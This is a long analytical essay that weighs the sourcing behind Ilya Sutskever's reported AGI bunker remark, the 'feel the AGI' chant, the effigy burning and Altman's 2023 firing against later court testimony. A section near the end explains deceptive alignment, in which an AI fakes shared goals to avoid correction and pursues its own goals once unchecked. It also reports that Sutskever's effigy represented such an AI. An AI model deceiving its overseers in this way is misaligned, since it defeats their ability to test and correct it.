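# Ilya Sutskever's reported bunker remark and the culture inside OpenAI

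## The people, the two books and how far their reporting has been checked

In the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told new researchers that the company would build a bunker before it released artificial general intelligence. The journalist Karen Hao reported the remark in her book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025. It is one of three main accounts of life inside OpenAI in those years, including the chants and the burning of an effigy. The others are Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, published the same day, and a 2023 *Atlantic* article by Hao and Charlie Warzel.

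Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. PBS, introducing an interview with Hao, described it as a system able to perform any intellectual task a person can. OpenAI's own definition, as quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, is less demanding and covers systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and people usually imagine it arriving after AGI. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. An unaligned superintelligence would pursue goals people didn't intend and be more capable than anyone trying to stop it, which is why some of the people building AGI were also afraid of it.

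Eleven people, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Hao explained to the podcast host Justin Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that the founders wanted to keep AI development away from the profit motive but then chose an approach so expensive that a nonprofit could not raise the money for it. They created a company with capped profits under the nonprofit, whose board stayed in charge of both. Altman, who had earlier run the startup accelerator Y Combinator, became chief executive.

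Sutskever was the scientist of the group. As a doctoral student under Geoffrey Hinton, he co-wrote a paper that Hao says more or less began the deep learning revolution, the turn to large neural networks that learn from data. Altman, who is not an AI researcher, was keen to have him. Hao told Hendrix that Sutskever was intense but also gentle, a "mystic philosopher mad scientist type" whom employees called the "chief emoji officer" because he reacted to so many of their messages. Readers of these accounts mostly see Sutskever as Hao describes him, and she had settled on that description well before the book. He left OpenAI in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

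### Three accounts, two reporters

The *Atlantic* article appeared on 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Hao and Warzel had interviewed ten current and former employees for it. On 20 November, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out that the article also drew on research for a book Hao was already writing. In May 2025 *The Atlantic* ran a second piece, adapted from the finished book. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, this piece was based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees.

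The 2023 article, the 2025 excerpt and *Empire of AI* all contain Hao's reporting, so a detail that appears in all three still comes from one reporter. Later coverage can hide this. Fortune (2025) took part of its account of senior executives' doubts about Altman from Hao's *Atlantic* piece. A reader who had seen *Fortune*, *The Atlantic* and the book might reasonably think the point had three separate sources.

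The book draws on "over 300 interviews with around 260 people", a passage quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. It also draws on a large collection of correspondence and documents, including Slack conversations. About 90 of the 260 were current or former OpenAI people, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. Many of the rest have no connection to OpenAI's offices, including data workers in Kenya and water activists in Chile.

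These totals are impressive, but they describe the whole book, and any one scene in a meeting room may depend on two or three of those people. Documents also help less with speech than with most things. Hao can quote a Slack message from a copy, but a spoken remark, such as the one about the bunker, survives only if somebody recorded it, wrote it down or remembers it.

OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao, and Altman would not speak to her. Hao says the company first promised her access and then broke that promise. Shortly before publication, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the coming books, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance, and that those two authors were at least trying to get things right. He did not name Hao's book. The post was clearly unfriendly to it but disputed no particular scene, so it is weak evidence against any of them. Hao told The Nerve in 2026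 that she had learned early to report without "front-door access".

Hagey, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, did have access to Altman. The publisher's page for her book, *The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025), cites more than 200 interviews; a bookseller's description gives the number as more than 250 and mentions hours spent with Altman. Her sources also included his family, friends, teachers, co-founders and investors. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called her book "the authorised version", though "no hagiography", and said Hao's account had more bite because she had been kept at a distance.

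Both approaches have drawbacks. Transformer's reviewer thought Hagey sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially over the agreements that OpenAI made departing staff sign. The same reviewer called Hao's reporting "exemplary" but her arguments often flimsy, and complained that she treats the idea of AGI as absurd and catastrophic risk as a distraction. That last complaint matters for the bunker remark because a writer who thinks AGI is close to a religious delusion will find a chief scientist's talk of bunkers very telling, and will probably give it a prominent place. This is a reason to be careful with the framing around the quotation, but a much weaker reason to doubt that Sutskever said it.

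Hagey reported separately from Hao, so their agreement is some evidence that their accounts are right. Transformer found that Hao corroborates "virtually everything" in Hagey's book. But reviewers have also noted that the two relied on mostly the same sources, which makes it harder to judge how strong that evidence is. If both interviewed the same former executive, their agreement shows that the executive told the story consistently and that neither reporter distorted it, but not that the story is true. Events that were documented at the time, or that people later described under oath, allow a better test, and Altman's firing is the best documented of them.

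### The firing, in the books and under oath

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman over a video call and said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all the staff looked ready to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within a week he was back in charge, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

On 22 November Hao told Hendrix that she had "absolutely no idea" why the firing had happened, and that Sutskever might have been "a central player or just the messenger". As background, her *Atlantic* article with Warzel had described two camps inside the company. One wanted to build on ChatGPT's success and ship more products. The other wanted to slow down because a hundred million people were using the system in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways. Many readers took this background for the cause. Willison, for example,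 wrote that the article "strongly supports the theory" that the firing came out of this quarrel over speed and safety.

The 2025 books have a different emphasis. In Hagey's account, as Transformer summarises it, the push against Altman began with Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, not with the independent directors whom most people had suspected. Murati complained in detail about Altman's "toxic" management style. She reportedly told Helen Toner, one of the directors, that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, would undermine them. Sutskever thought Altman was dishonest and "was terrified" of what would happen if Altman learned that he and Murati were talking to the board. A passage from Hagey's book that Manton (2025) quotes partly explains the chaos that followed. The directors felt unable to reveal that much of their most detailed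 evidence had come from Murati. They were relying on her to calm the staff while she was leading the staff's revolt.

Hao tells much the same story in harsher terms. She writes that several senior executives described Altman's behaviour to the board as abuse and manipulation, and that he seemingly lied to the directors even while they were confronting him about lying. She also covers safety concerns. In the *Atlantic* excerpt, Sutskever tells three board members that Altman is the wrong person to have "the finger on the button for AGI", and the directors have already found Altman less than forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board protocols.

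Several of these people later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit. Lawyers questioned Sutskever in a deposition on 1 October 2025, and he testified at the trial in Oakland, California, on 11 May 2026. He confirmed that he had prepared a document on Altman's dishonesty at the board's request, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The 52-page document described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of setting executives against one another. Fortune (2026) reports that it also blamed this conduct for a loss of trust and productivity. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

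Toner and Murati also gave evidence that fits. Toner spoke of a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati said in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. The lack of a single cause may also explain why the firing baffled outsiders. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director and an investor in OpenAI, phoned people to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence. In an account of those days copied on Readwise, he recalls looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and finding nothing.

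On the main points, then, the books hold up well:

| Claim | Before the testimony | Under oath |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's part | Hao, November 2023: central player or messenger, unknown. Hagey, 2025: he and Murati began it | He wrote the memo and had long discussed removal with Murati |
| The reason | Many readers in 2023: a clash over speed and safety. Both books: mainly dishonesty and manipulation | Sutskever and Toner: a pattern of behaviour, with honesty at its centre |
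| Murati's part | Hagey: a main source of the board's evidence | Sutskever: they discussed removal at length. Murati: Altman undermined her |

The second row comes closest to a correction, though it corrects the public's reading of the 2023 article more than the article itself. It bears on the bunker remark because retellings often link the remark to Sutskever's role in firing Altman and conclude that fear of AGI drove the firing. Sutskever's testimony gives that story a little support. He said that no "grand goal" was well served by the way Altman behaved, and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. In his account, safety was one of the things that dishonesty endangered. He is not reported to have said that Altman was about to release something dangerous.

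Reports describe the often repeated "year" in two ways. Reuters opens its report by saying that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence, but then says in the next paragraph that he had been thinking about acting against Altman for at least a year. Bloomberg Government also describes a year of thinking about his concerns. The second version is probably safer, because he wrote the document at the board's request. Either way, the year includes the summer of 2023, so when Sutskever reportedly talked to new researchers about a bunker, he had already been considering for months whether the company's chief executive should go.

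Sutskever knew less of this at first hand than the length of the memo suggests. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo takes him through screenshots that Sutskever had got from Murati and put in the memo. He had also relied on her for a claim about how Altman came to leave Y Combinator, which he had believed and had not checked with the people concerned. He told the lawyers that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. How Altman left was still in dispute in 2026, when Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, objected to a new account of it. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi replied that Graham's objection did not contradict what the account said.

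The agreement between the books and the memo is weaker corroboration because much of their evidence may come from one well-placed person, Murati. Hagey names her as a main source of the board's evidence, Sutskever's memo relied on her, and she also features in Hao's account of the executives' complaints. Murati has since said some of this under oath, which helps, but her testimony is still her view of a man she had worked under and fallen out with.

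Sutskever's interests, at least, do not obviously favour the story he told. He put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion in May 2026, so damage to the company would cost him a great deal. A reader's comment on the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* points out that he did not know who was paying his lawyers and assumed it was OpenAI. He therefore had reasons to go easy on the company's chief executive, but he stood by the memo's central charge. He also stood by his change of mind, saying he had signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. The remaining directors had meanwhile discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival company, would take over OpenAI's leadership, and he was "not excited" about the idea.

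On 18 May 2026 the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied to anybody.

Reuters' report of Sutskever's court appearance doesn't mention the bunker, the chants or the effigy, and there is no sign that anyone raised them at his deposition. Little can be inferred from this, because the case was about promises, money and control, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told Molo that existential risk, the danger of AI destroying humanity, was outside the scope of the trial. Musk's lawyers had little reason to ask about a bunker, and Sutskever had no reason to bring it up. The sworn evidence therefore supports Hao's reporting on the firing, but the bunker remark still rests on her sources. The evidence does make her somewhat more credible in general, since she also relied on unnamed insiders for the firing and the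 named people later confirmed her account.

### The water figure

A water-use figure in *Empire of AI* was badly wrong. It concerned a data centre that Google planned in Chile during a historic drought. In May 2025 Hao told Hendrix that the centre would have used more than a thousand times as much water as local residents typically consumed. The writer Andy Masley and others checked the book's arithmetic, and in November 2025 Hao acknowledged on X that a unit conversion mistake had made the published figure too high by a factor of a thousand, which removes most of the difference she had described.

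Hao's mistake with the water figure matters only a little for a quotation from an unnamed OpenAI researcher, because a reporter can be poor at converting units and still be scrupulous about reporting speech. Hao also admitted the mistake publicly. Still, she and her publisher missed the error in a startling number that suited the book's argument, and the bunker remark is a startling detail that suits the argument too. The error in the water figure was also much easier to catch, since outsiders could redo the sum. If Hao's sources misremembered a word of what Sutskever said, only someone who was in the room could correct it.

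## The bunker remark: what was said, who reported it and what it meant

Every account of the remark goes back to a short scene in Hao's *Atlantic* excerpt of May 2025, which Slashdot copied at length. In the summer of 2023, Sutskever was meeting a group of new researchers and, Hao writes, "laid out a plan". "Once we all get into the bunker", he began, and a researcher asked, "the bunker?" Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He added that it was of course "going to be optional whether you want to get into the bunker".

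Between Sutskever's reply and his line about the bunker being optional, Hao gives the reason for the bunker in two sentences without quotation marks. She writes that governments around the world would badly want such a powerful technology, so the core scientists working on it would need protection. Since these sentences fall in the middle of Sutskever's speech, Hao probably got them from the researcher who gave her the dialogue, but she doesn't say so. They may summarise what he said in the room or on other occasions, and some of the explanation may be Hao's own. This uncertainty matters because nobody has reported any other reason for the bunker, and most of the argument about what Sutskever meant depends on this one.

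Hao also reports that Sutskever had started to spend half his time on AI safety, and that he struck people around him as more excited and more afraid than ever before. Hinton, his former doctoral adviser, told her that Sutskever now believed AGI was imminent, and a second person familiar with his thinking agreed, but she doesn't name a source for the bunker remark.

### One witness and two supporting sources

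The dialogue comes from one unnamed researcher who was at the meeting and who, in Hao's telling, was also the person who interrupted. This makes the source a good one in some ways, because people tend to remember stopping a senior colleague to ask whether they heard correctly. But it also means that the only account of the exchange comes from a participant, and Hao cites none of the other researchers in the room.

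Two other sources told Hao that Sutskever "commonly mentioned such a bunker". They support the claim that he talked about a bunker but not the wording of the remark, and Hao doesn't place them at the meeting. She also doesn't say whether they had heard him mention a bunker themselves, though that is the natural reading. Still, their accounts make it unlikely that the witness invented the bunker or misheard another word. Later in the excerpt, Hao writes that Sutskever began to speak "more regularly" about the idea around the middle of 2023, so he had presumably raised it before then.

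The exact words are less certain than the gist. Almost two years passed between the meeting and publication, and Hao mentions no recording or notes. Someone who heard Sutskever say that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI would probably remember that for a long time, but might well forget or add the word "definitely". Arguments that depend on that word therefore need more caution.

Hagey does not appear to offer a second account. The outlets that source the remark credit Hao or *The Atlantic*, and none cites Hagey's book, although a second source would have strengthened the story. Readers may also have seen the excerpt under two titles. Briefly's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman* has the same opening lines as the text on Slashdot, so it is another copy of Hao's article and adds no evidence.

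Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI has publicly confirmed or denied the remark. In their *Fortune* story, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) reported that neither had responded to a request for comment made "out of normal hours". The story is timed at 7.50 a.m. on the US east coast, or 4.50 a.m. in California, so the lack of a response is almost no evidence either way. The continued lack of a public denial is slightly stronger evidence that the report is accurate, since the story travelled widely and Sutskever could easily have corrected it. But he may simply not have wanted to draw more attention to it.

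### The word "rapture"

The other quotation that made the story famous came from the same researcher, who told Hao there was "a group of people", Sutskever among them, "who believe that building AGI will bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture."

A colleague used the word "rapture" to describe what Sutskever and some others believed, and the colleague sounds like someone who did not share the belief. Sutskever himself is not reported to have used the word. In the Christian teaching that the word comes from, the rapture is when God takes believers up to heaven, before or during the troubles at the end of the world. The colleague may have meant that Sutskever expected AGI to transform human life suddenly and completely, with salvation for some, or only that the group talked about AGI with religious intensity. The word "literally" doesn't settle which, because people often use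 it just for emphasis.

The word also suited Hao's argument that "quasi-religious movements" had grown up within Silicon Valley, as she told Democracy Now! in *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, she writes that the Doomers, who feared catastrophe from AI, and the Boomers, who wanted to go faster, were "preaching from the same bible". Other chapters have titles such as "Ascension", "The Two Prophets" and "Deliverance".

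### How the story changed in retelling

Hao mentioned the bunker and the rapture next to each other but did not say that the bunker was for surviving the rapture. Several outlets reported that it was. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan for AGI Apocalypse Revealed* (2025), the bunker would protect top researchers from an end-of-the-world "rapture" set off by the release of AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human intelligence* likewise described staff taking cover from "an unprecedented rapture". Sheltering from the rapture makes little sense even in religious terms, since believers hope to be included in it. More importantly, these articles replace the reason in Hao's text, which is about governments, with one that nobody had reported.

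*Fortune* kept the reason but made the sourcing look stronger than it was. Hetzner and Ivanova attributed the line about the bunker being optional to "people present at the time", but Hao attributes it to one person. Al-Sibai's article for the website Futurism, *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, went further and said that "two other people present for the exchange" had confirmed that Sutskever mentioned a bunker. Hao's two other sources described only what Sutskever commonly said. Al-Sibai's version therefore gives the conversation three witnesses instead of one, which would be much stronger evidence if it were true. Al-Sibai also left out the governments and ran the two halves of Sutskever's answer together, so readers will very likely think the bunker was for hiding from AGI.

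The retellings also changed Sutskever's tone. In Al-Sibai's version he spoke "matter-of-factly", and in VICE's *Openai's Top Scientists Wanted to 'Build a Bunker' Before Releasing Agi* he "casually declared" that the company would build a bunker, but Hao describes no tone. VICE also altered the order of the conversation. In its version, a researcher responded to the declaration by asking if he was serious, and he "doubled down". In Hao's version, the researcher asked only what bunker he was talking about, before he had said that OpenAI would definitely build one. So nobody is known to have asked Sutskever whether he meant it. VICE also called the rapture "not metaphorical".

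NDTV and Windows Central also changed the audience, describing the new researchers in Hao's account as "key scientists", which made a remark to recent arrivals look like a discussion among the people who ran the science. Headlines at Windows Central and VICE attributed the wish for a bunker to OpenAI's scientists in the plural, though Hao attributes it to Sutskever alone. Windows Central also stated that Sutskever had "declined to comment", which implies a decision, without saying who had asked him. *Fortune* had reported only that he did not respond.

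*Doomsday bunker and AGI "rapture"* may be the loosest version. It is a repost that lists three other outlets as its sources, but not the *Atlantic* excerpt or the book. It includes a "sweltering summer morning", a "fallout shelter", a suggestion that the bunker might serve as a "staging ground" for influencing how AGI developed, and a claim that the idea faded away when Sutskever left OpenAI. Hao's passage contains none of these details, and the repost offers no other evidence for them.

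In October 2026, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 correctly reported, in *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么*, that Sutskever was speaking to new researchers about protecting core scientists, that entry would be voluntary and that the bunker was only a proposal. But the article grouped his remark with Mark Zuckerberg's underground shelter in Hawaii, Peter Thiel's land in New Zealand and reports that some early Anthropic employees were thinking of buying remote property, and it concluded that Sutskever was already somewhat afraid of his own technology. He may well have been, since people around him told Hao that he seemed more afraid than before, but the bunker is weak evidence for it. Zuckerberg and Thiel spent their own money on private land, while Sutskever talked about a shelter that a company would build for its staff. If Hao's paraphrase is right, his reason was mainly what governments might do.

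### What Sutskever may have meant

The Morning Telegraph was more careful than most in saying it remained unclear whether he was speaking literally or metaphorically. Hao's text rules out neither, but it makes some interpretations more likely than others.

Much of the wording fits a literal plan. Sutskever began with "once we all get into the bunker", as if the decision to build it had already been made. He used the word "definitely" and said the bunker would come before the release of AGI. Even his remark that it would be optional addresses the practical question of whether staff would have to go in. He also raised the idea often enough that two other people mentioned it to a reporter.

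No one has reported any step toward building the bunker, such as a site, a budget, a design, a board discussion or an employee assigned to look into it. Hao's sources say that Sutskever thought AGI was imminent, and an underground shelter for a research team would take a long time to build. If he also believed that the bunker had to come first, he should have been looking for land in 2023. This makes it harder to argue that the bunker was for later and that he simply left the company before the time came.

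According to The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), court filings from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed that foundations linked to it had discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building bunkers there for a catastrophe that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. Nobody carried out the plan. It was stranger than Sutskever's idea, but it specified a location and a scenario and was recorded in documents. The comparison is not quite fair, because those documents came out only through a bankruptcy and OpenAI has never had one. Still, it shows that people could discuss a bunker seriously without building it, and that a proposal that had got that far would probably have included a place.

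"Bunker" could also have been Sutskever's shorthand for a secured research site, like the guarded laboratories where governments keep their weapons scientists. Hao's paraphrase fits this interpretation very well. If governments want a technology badly enough, the people who know how to build it have to worry about spies, theft and perhaps kidnapping, and guards and controlled entry protect against those dangers better than a shelter stocked with food. *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh's interview with him when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, lists "leaks and spies" among its topics, although a host's choice of topic is only slight evidence of the guest's own worries. The quoted words fit less well, because people work at a secure site for years, while "get into the bunker" suggests that they go in when something happens. This interpretation also depends heavily on the two sentences whose origin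 is least clear.

Another argument supports the part about governments, whatever sort of building he had in mind. A bunker would be useless against a hostile superintelligence, which could find the people inside and break in. It might help for a while against other people in the turmoil around AGI's arrival, when states could fight over the technology or try to seize it. Some readers think this is too obvious for anyone at OpenAI to have missed. A commenter on *OpenAI employees now is the time to stop doing good work* wrote of Altman and his bunker, "He knows it won't save him". Sutskever was spending half his working time on safety and would surely have seen this too. He also spoke of OpenAI *releasing* AGI, which suggests a system its makers still control. So the retellings in which the scientists hide from the AGI itself attribute to him a rather foolish belief that Hao never reported.

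Sutskever may have been half joking. The assurance that the bunker will of course be optional sounds like a deadpan joke, and Hao has described him elsewhere as both intense and playful. His repetition of the remark is only weak evidence against this, because people repeat jokes too. But the researcher who was there did not recount it as a joke. That person went straight from describing the bunker to describing a group who believed in a rapture, which suggests that Sutskever had seemed to mean it. The explanation about governments is also rather serious for a joke. Still, tone is the part of a conversation that people remember least reliably, so it remains quite possible that he spoke partly in humor. That would not show that he disbelieved what he was saying, since people often joke about what worries them.

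Or he may have been trying to give the newcomers a sense of mission. He was telling recent recruits that governments would covet their work and that the company would have to protect them, which implied that they mattered enormously. By saying "we all," he immediately included them in the inner group. In Hao's excerpt, sources familiar with Sutskever's thinking also say that by the middle of 2023 he was losing faith that OpenAI could keep up the technical progress needed to reach AGI. If so, when he said "before we release AGI," he was expressing more confidence to the new researchers than he felt.

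That is far from enough to show that the bunker was hype. The remark stayed out of print for almost two years, which suggests it wasn't meant to impress investors or the public. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, also gives evidence against the cynical view. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he never found a "smoke-filled room" where insiders laughed at people who took safety seriously, and that the staff he met were "dead serious" about getting AI right. He admitted that he had mostly dealt with colleagues who cared about safety, but Sutskever was by then one of them. A leader can rouse his staff with something he sincerely believes, and the two other sources suggest that Sutskever did not raise the subject only with new arrivals.

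These interpretations overlap, and Sutskever may have had more than one in mind. Most likely, he expected OpenAI's scientists to need physical protection from other people around the time AGI arrived, and "bunker" was his vivid and perhaps slightly humorous word for it. There was probably never a practical plan to build one. If Hao's paraphrase turned out to be her own interpretation, the case that he meant protection from other people would be much weaker, and fear of the technology itself would again be a serious possibility.

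## The "feel the AGI" chants, the burned effigy and the divisions among staff

Sutskever talked about the bunker to a small group of newcomers. His colleagues took part in or watched the chant and the burning of the effigy, so those episodes look like better evidence about the company as a whole than the bunker remark does.

### The chant and the phrase

The source for the chant is Hao and Warzel's November 2023 *Atlantic* article, which reported that Sutskever led employees in shouting "Feel the AGI" at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party. The narrator of *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, a video from the days after the firing, retells the article and says that "feel the AGI" was Sutskever's constant refrain.

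The narrator adds that Sutskever used to ask "do you feel the AGI" in job interviews. The source appears to be Adam Roberts, a researcher who later joined Google DeepMind. If Sutskever did ask this, the phrase was more than a party joke, though the question would also have quickly shown whether a candidate thought the idea of AGI was silly.

Hao told Hendrix that she understood the phrase as Sutskever's way of reminding colleagues that they were building a "human-loving" superintelligence, that people would love it back, and that this would bring humanity to "nirvana". She was paraphrasing him, so "nirvana" may be her word. The idea of a loving superintelligence is certainly his, because the video includes a clip, which the narrator dates to two weeks earlier, of Sutskever talking about "the humanity loving superintelligence".

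Jan Leike later used the phrase as a reproach. He and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 and gave four years to work out how to make superintelligent AI safe. Leike resigned in May 2024. In a farewell thread quoted by Fortune (2024), he told OpenAI's employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with "the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing". He also said he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. Since he told them to "learn" the feeling, he evidently thought that many of them still did not take AGI seriously enough about a year and a half after the party.

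Roetzer, an outside commentator who wrote up Leike's departure with the Marketing AI Institute, said that people at OpenAI often used the phrase "in some tongue-in-cheek ways" but that it also had "a serious aspect". His description fits the other evidence. People could use the same words to express hope, test a job candidate, get a laugh or tell someone off, and a recording of the party, if one existed, would not show which of these the people chanting had in mind.

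### Two versions of the effigy

The same *Atlantic* article first reported the effigy. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy to show his commitment* (2023), two people familiar with the event told *The Atlantic* that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden figure of an "unaligned" AI from a local artist. He set fire to it at a leadership retreat "earlier this year", which would mean 2023, to symbolize OpenAI's commitment to building AI in humanity's interests. It is unclear whether Hao's two sources witnessed the burning, because "familiar with the event" can describe people who weren't there, and reporters sometimes use the phrase to protect people who were.

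In *Empire of AI*, Hao gives a different date and more detail. The retreat takes place in September 2022 at Tenaya Lodge, a resort near Yosemite National Park in California, and the scientists around the fire are wearing bathrobes. Sutskever tells them the effigy represents an AI that OpenAI had built and believed to be aligned, but that turned out to be deceitful.

Hao probably corrected the date after further interviews in the year and a half between the article and the book. The detail about the bathrobes also suggests that at least one of her later sources was at the fire. Sutskever could have burned two effigies at two retreats, but nobody has reported that. In both versions, the burning took place at a retreat for senior people, separately from the chant at the holiday party.

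The corrected date affects the explanation of Sutskever's behaviour. In the video, the narrator goes straight from the turmoil after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 to Sutskever starting to act "a bit like a spiritual leader", and then describes the chant and the effigy. Hao similarly told Hendrix that everyone at OpenAI felt on top of the world after ChatGPT, and that this had amplified Sutskever's "natural spiritual mystic tendencies". That may well explain a chant at a party a few weeks after the launch, but it can't explain the burning of the effigy in September, before the public had seen ChatGPT.

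### What the burning acted out

The two versions do not contradict each other about the figure's meaning, since a deceitful AI is also an unaligned one, and the article's sources may have given only the short description. The book's longer version is more interesting because the figure Sutskever burns represents an AI that the company had thought was good, rather than one that was plainly bad. That makes the ceremony about a specific technical problem.

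Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system acquires goals its makers did not intend but acts as if it shared theirs so that they won't correct it. Such a system would pass their tests, then pursue its own goals once it had the chance.

The problem comes from how developers train these systems. They reward good behaviour, but a system that shares its developers' goals and one that only pretends to can behave identically, and so earn the same rewards, as long as the pretender expects to be checked. Rewarding good behaviour more doesn't separate the two. Developers would need to examine the system's goals directly or test it without the system detecting the test. Alignment researchers had been writing about this since at least 2019, and the scientists at the retreat would probably have recognised it.

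Sutskever's ceremony skipped the hardest part of the problem, which is detecting that the machine is lying. In his story, OpenAI finds this out. He acted out the decision that comes next, when a company has to destroy the most valuable thing it has ever made. A chief scientist who worried about commercial pressure had a good reason to make the company's leaders picture that decision before any money was at stake.

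The account of his speech, like that of the bunker dialogue, depends on people's memories, but later events give it some support. Ten months after the retreat, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, with Sutskever as one of its two leaders and a promise of 20% of the company's computing power. The worry behind the effigy thus led to a team with resources and a deadline, while nobody has reported any similar step towards a bunker.

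### Doomers, Boomers and overworked staff

Hao's *Gods and Demons* traces the Doomers largely to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good. They multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be, so even a small chance of human extinction can outweigh almost anything else. "Rogue" AI joined pandemics and nuclear war among their main concerns. Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research connected to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, more than twice the average of the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged members to take jobs at the companies they thought most needed watching. Some of OpenAI's most worried people had left to found Anthropic, and Hao writes that the new arrivals "restocked" OpenAI's safety camp.

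The Boomers' movement, effective accelerationism, began largely as a joke at the altruists' expense, but its followers came to believe seriously that people have a moral duty to advance technology as fast as they can. Hao thinks the two sides had more in common than they admitted, which is why she describes them as sharing a "bible". Both talked about AGI as nearly inevitable and "with a religious ferocity", and each claimed the moral authority to keep AI development in its own hands. That last observation is her strongest, and it would be just as strong without the comparison to religion, because people who think a technology may save or destroy the world and conclude that they should control it deserve some suspicion.

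The labels describe the movements better than they describe the staff. Altman was already writing about different "tribes" at OpenAI in 2019, before most of this money arrived. Some of the quarrel over speed in 2023 had ordinary causes, which the video's narrator lists from Hao and Warzel's article. ChatGPT's servers kept crashing, and the company took computing power from research teams to handle the traffic. When GPT-4 came out, customers tried to exploit a $20 free credit, so managers moved people from the small trust and safety team, which dealt with abuse of the product, to work on fraud. Some safety staff struggled with their mental health. Employees found out a colleague had lost their job when their name disappeared from Slack.

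An employee who wanted OpenAI to slow down that year may have feared extinction or may just have been overworked, and "Doomer" describes only the first kind. The Doomers also had a grievance that people in many companies would recognise. Hao writes that several techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Many Doomers felt that the company had taken their work and used it for the opposite of its purpose.

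### Thiel's warning

Hagey pays more attention to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky, a writer, has long argued that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and his readers formed much of the online "rationalist" movement. Thiel, an investor and friend of Altman's, gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early days and later turned against its ideas.

According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report based on Hagey's book, Thiel raised the subject with Altman at a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing. Thiel said Altman didn't understand how Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff".

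Thiel did not work at OpenAI, and "half" sounds like a casual estimate. The staff's readiness to follow Altman to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had no power to stop them, is strong evidence against that estimate. Some employees who believed Yudkowsky's argument could still have signed the letter for Altman's return, because they had shares to protect and friends who were signing. But it's hard to imagine that half the company firmly believed the argument when almost all of the staff offered to continue the work at one of the largest software companies in the world.

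The story is better evidence about Altman's circle than about his staff. If Hagey's account is correct, just before the board acted, a powerful friend told Altman that a sect had taken over much of his workforce.

### How good the religious comparison is

Other writers had compared OpenAI to a religion well before Hao's book. In *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) called the crisis "a fight between God and Money" and traced the rationalists' ideas back to science fiction about computers that become gods. He also cited the novelist Ken MacLeod's name for the moment when machines outthink people, "the Rapture of the Nerds". The joke was already old, and the researcher who told Hao about a "rapture" may have had it in mind. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* called the firing "less a managerial dispute than a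 religious schism".

Both pieces date from the days after the firing, when hardly anyone outside the board knew the reason for it. Emmett Shear, the board's newly appointed chief executive, had already said by the time Farrell wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". The later testimony about Altman's honesty mostly supports Shear. The Nation's writer played down the idea of a managerial dispute, but that explanation turned out to be much nearer the truth.

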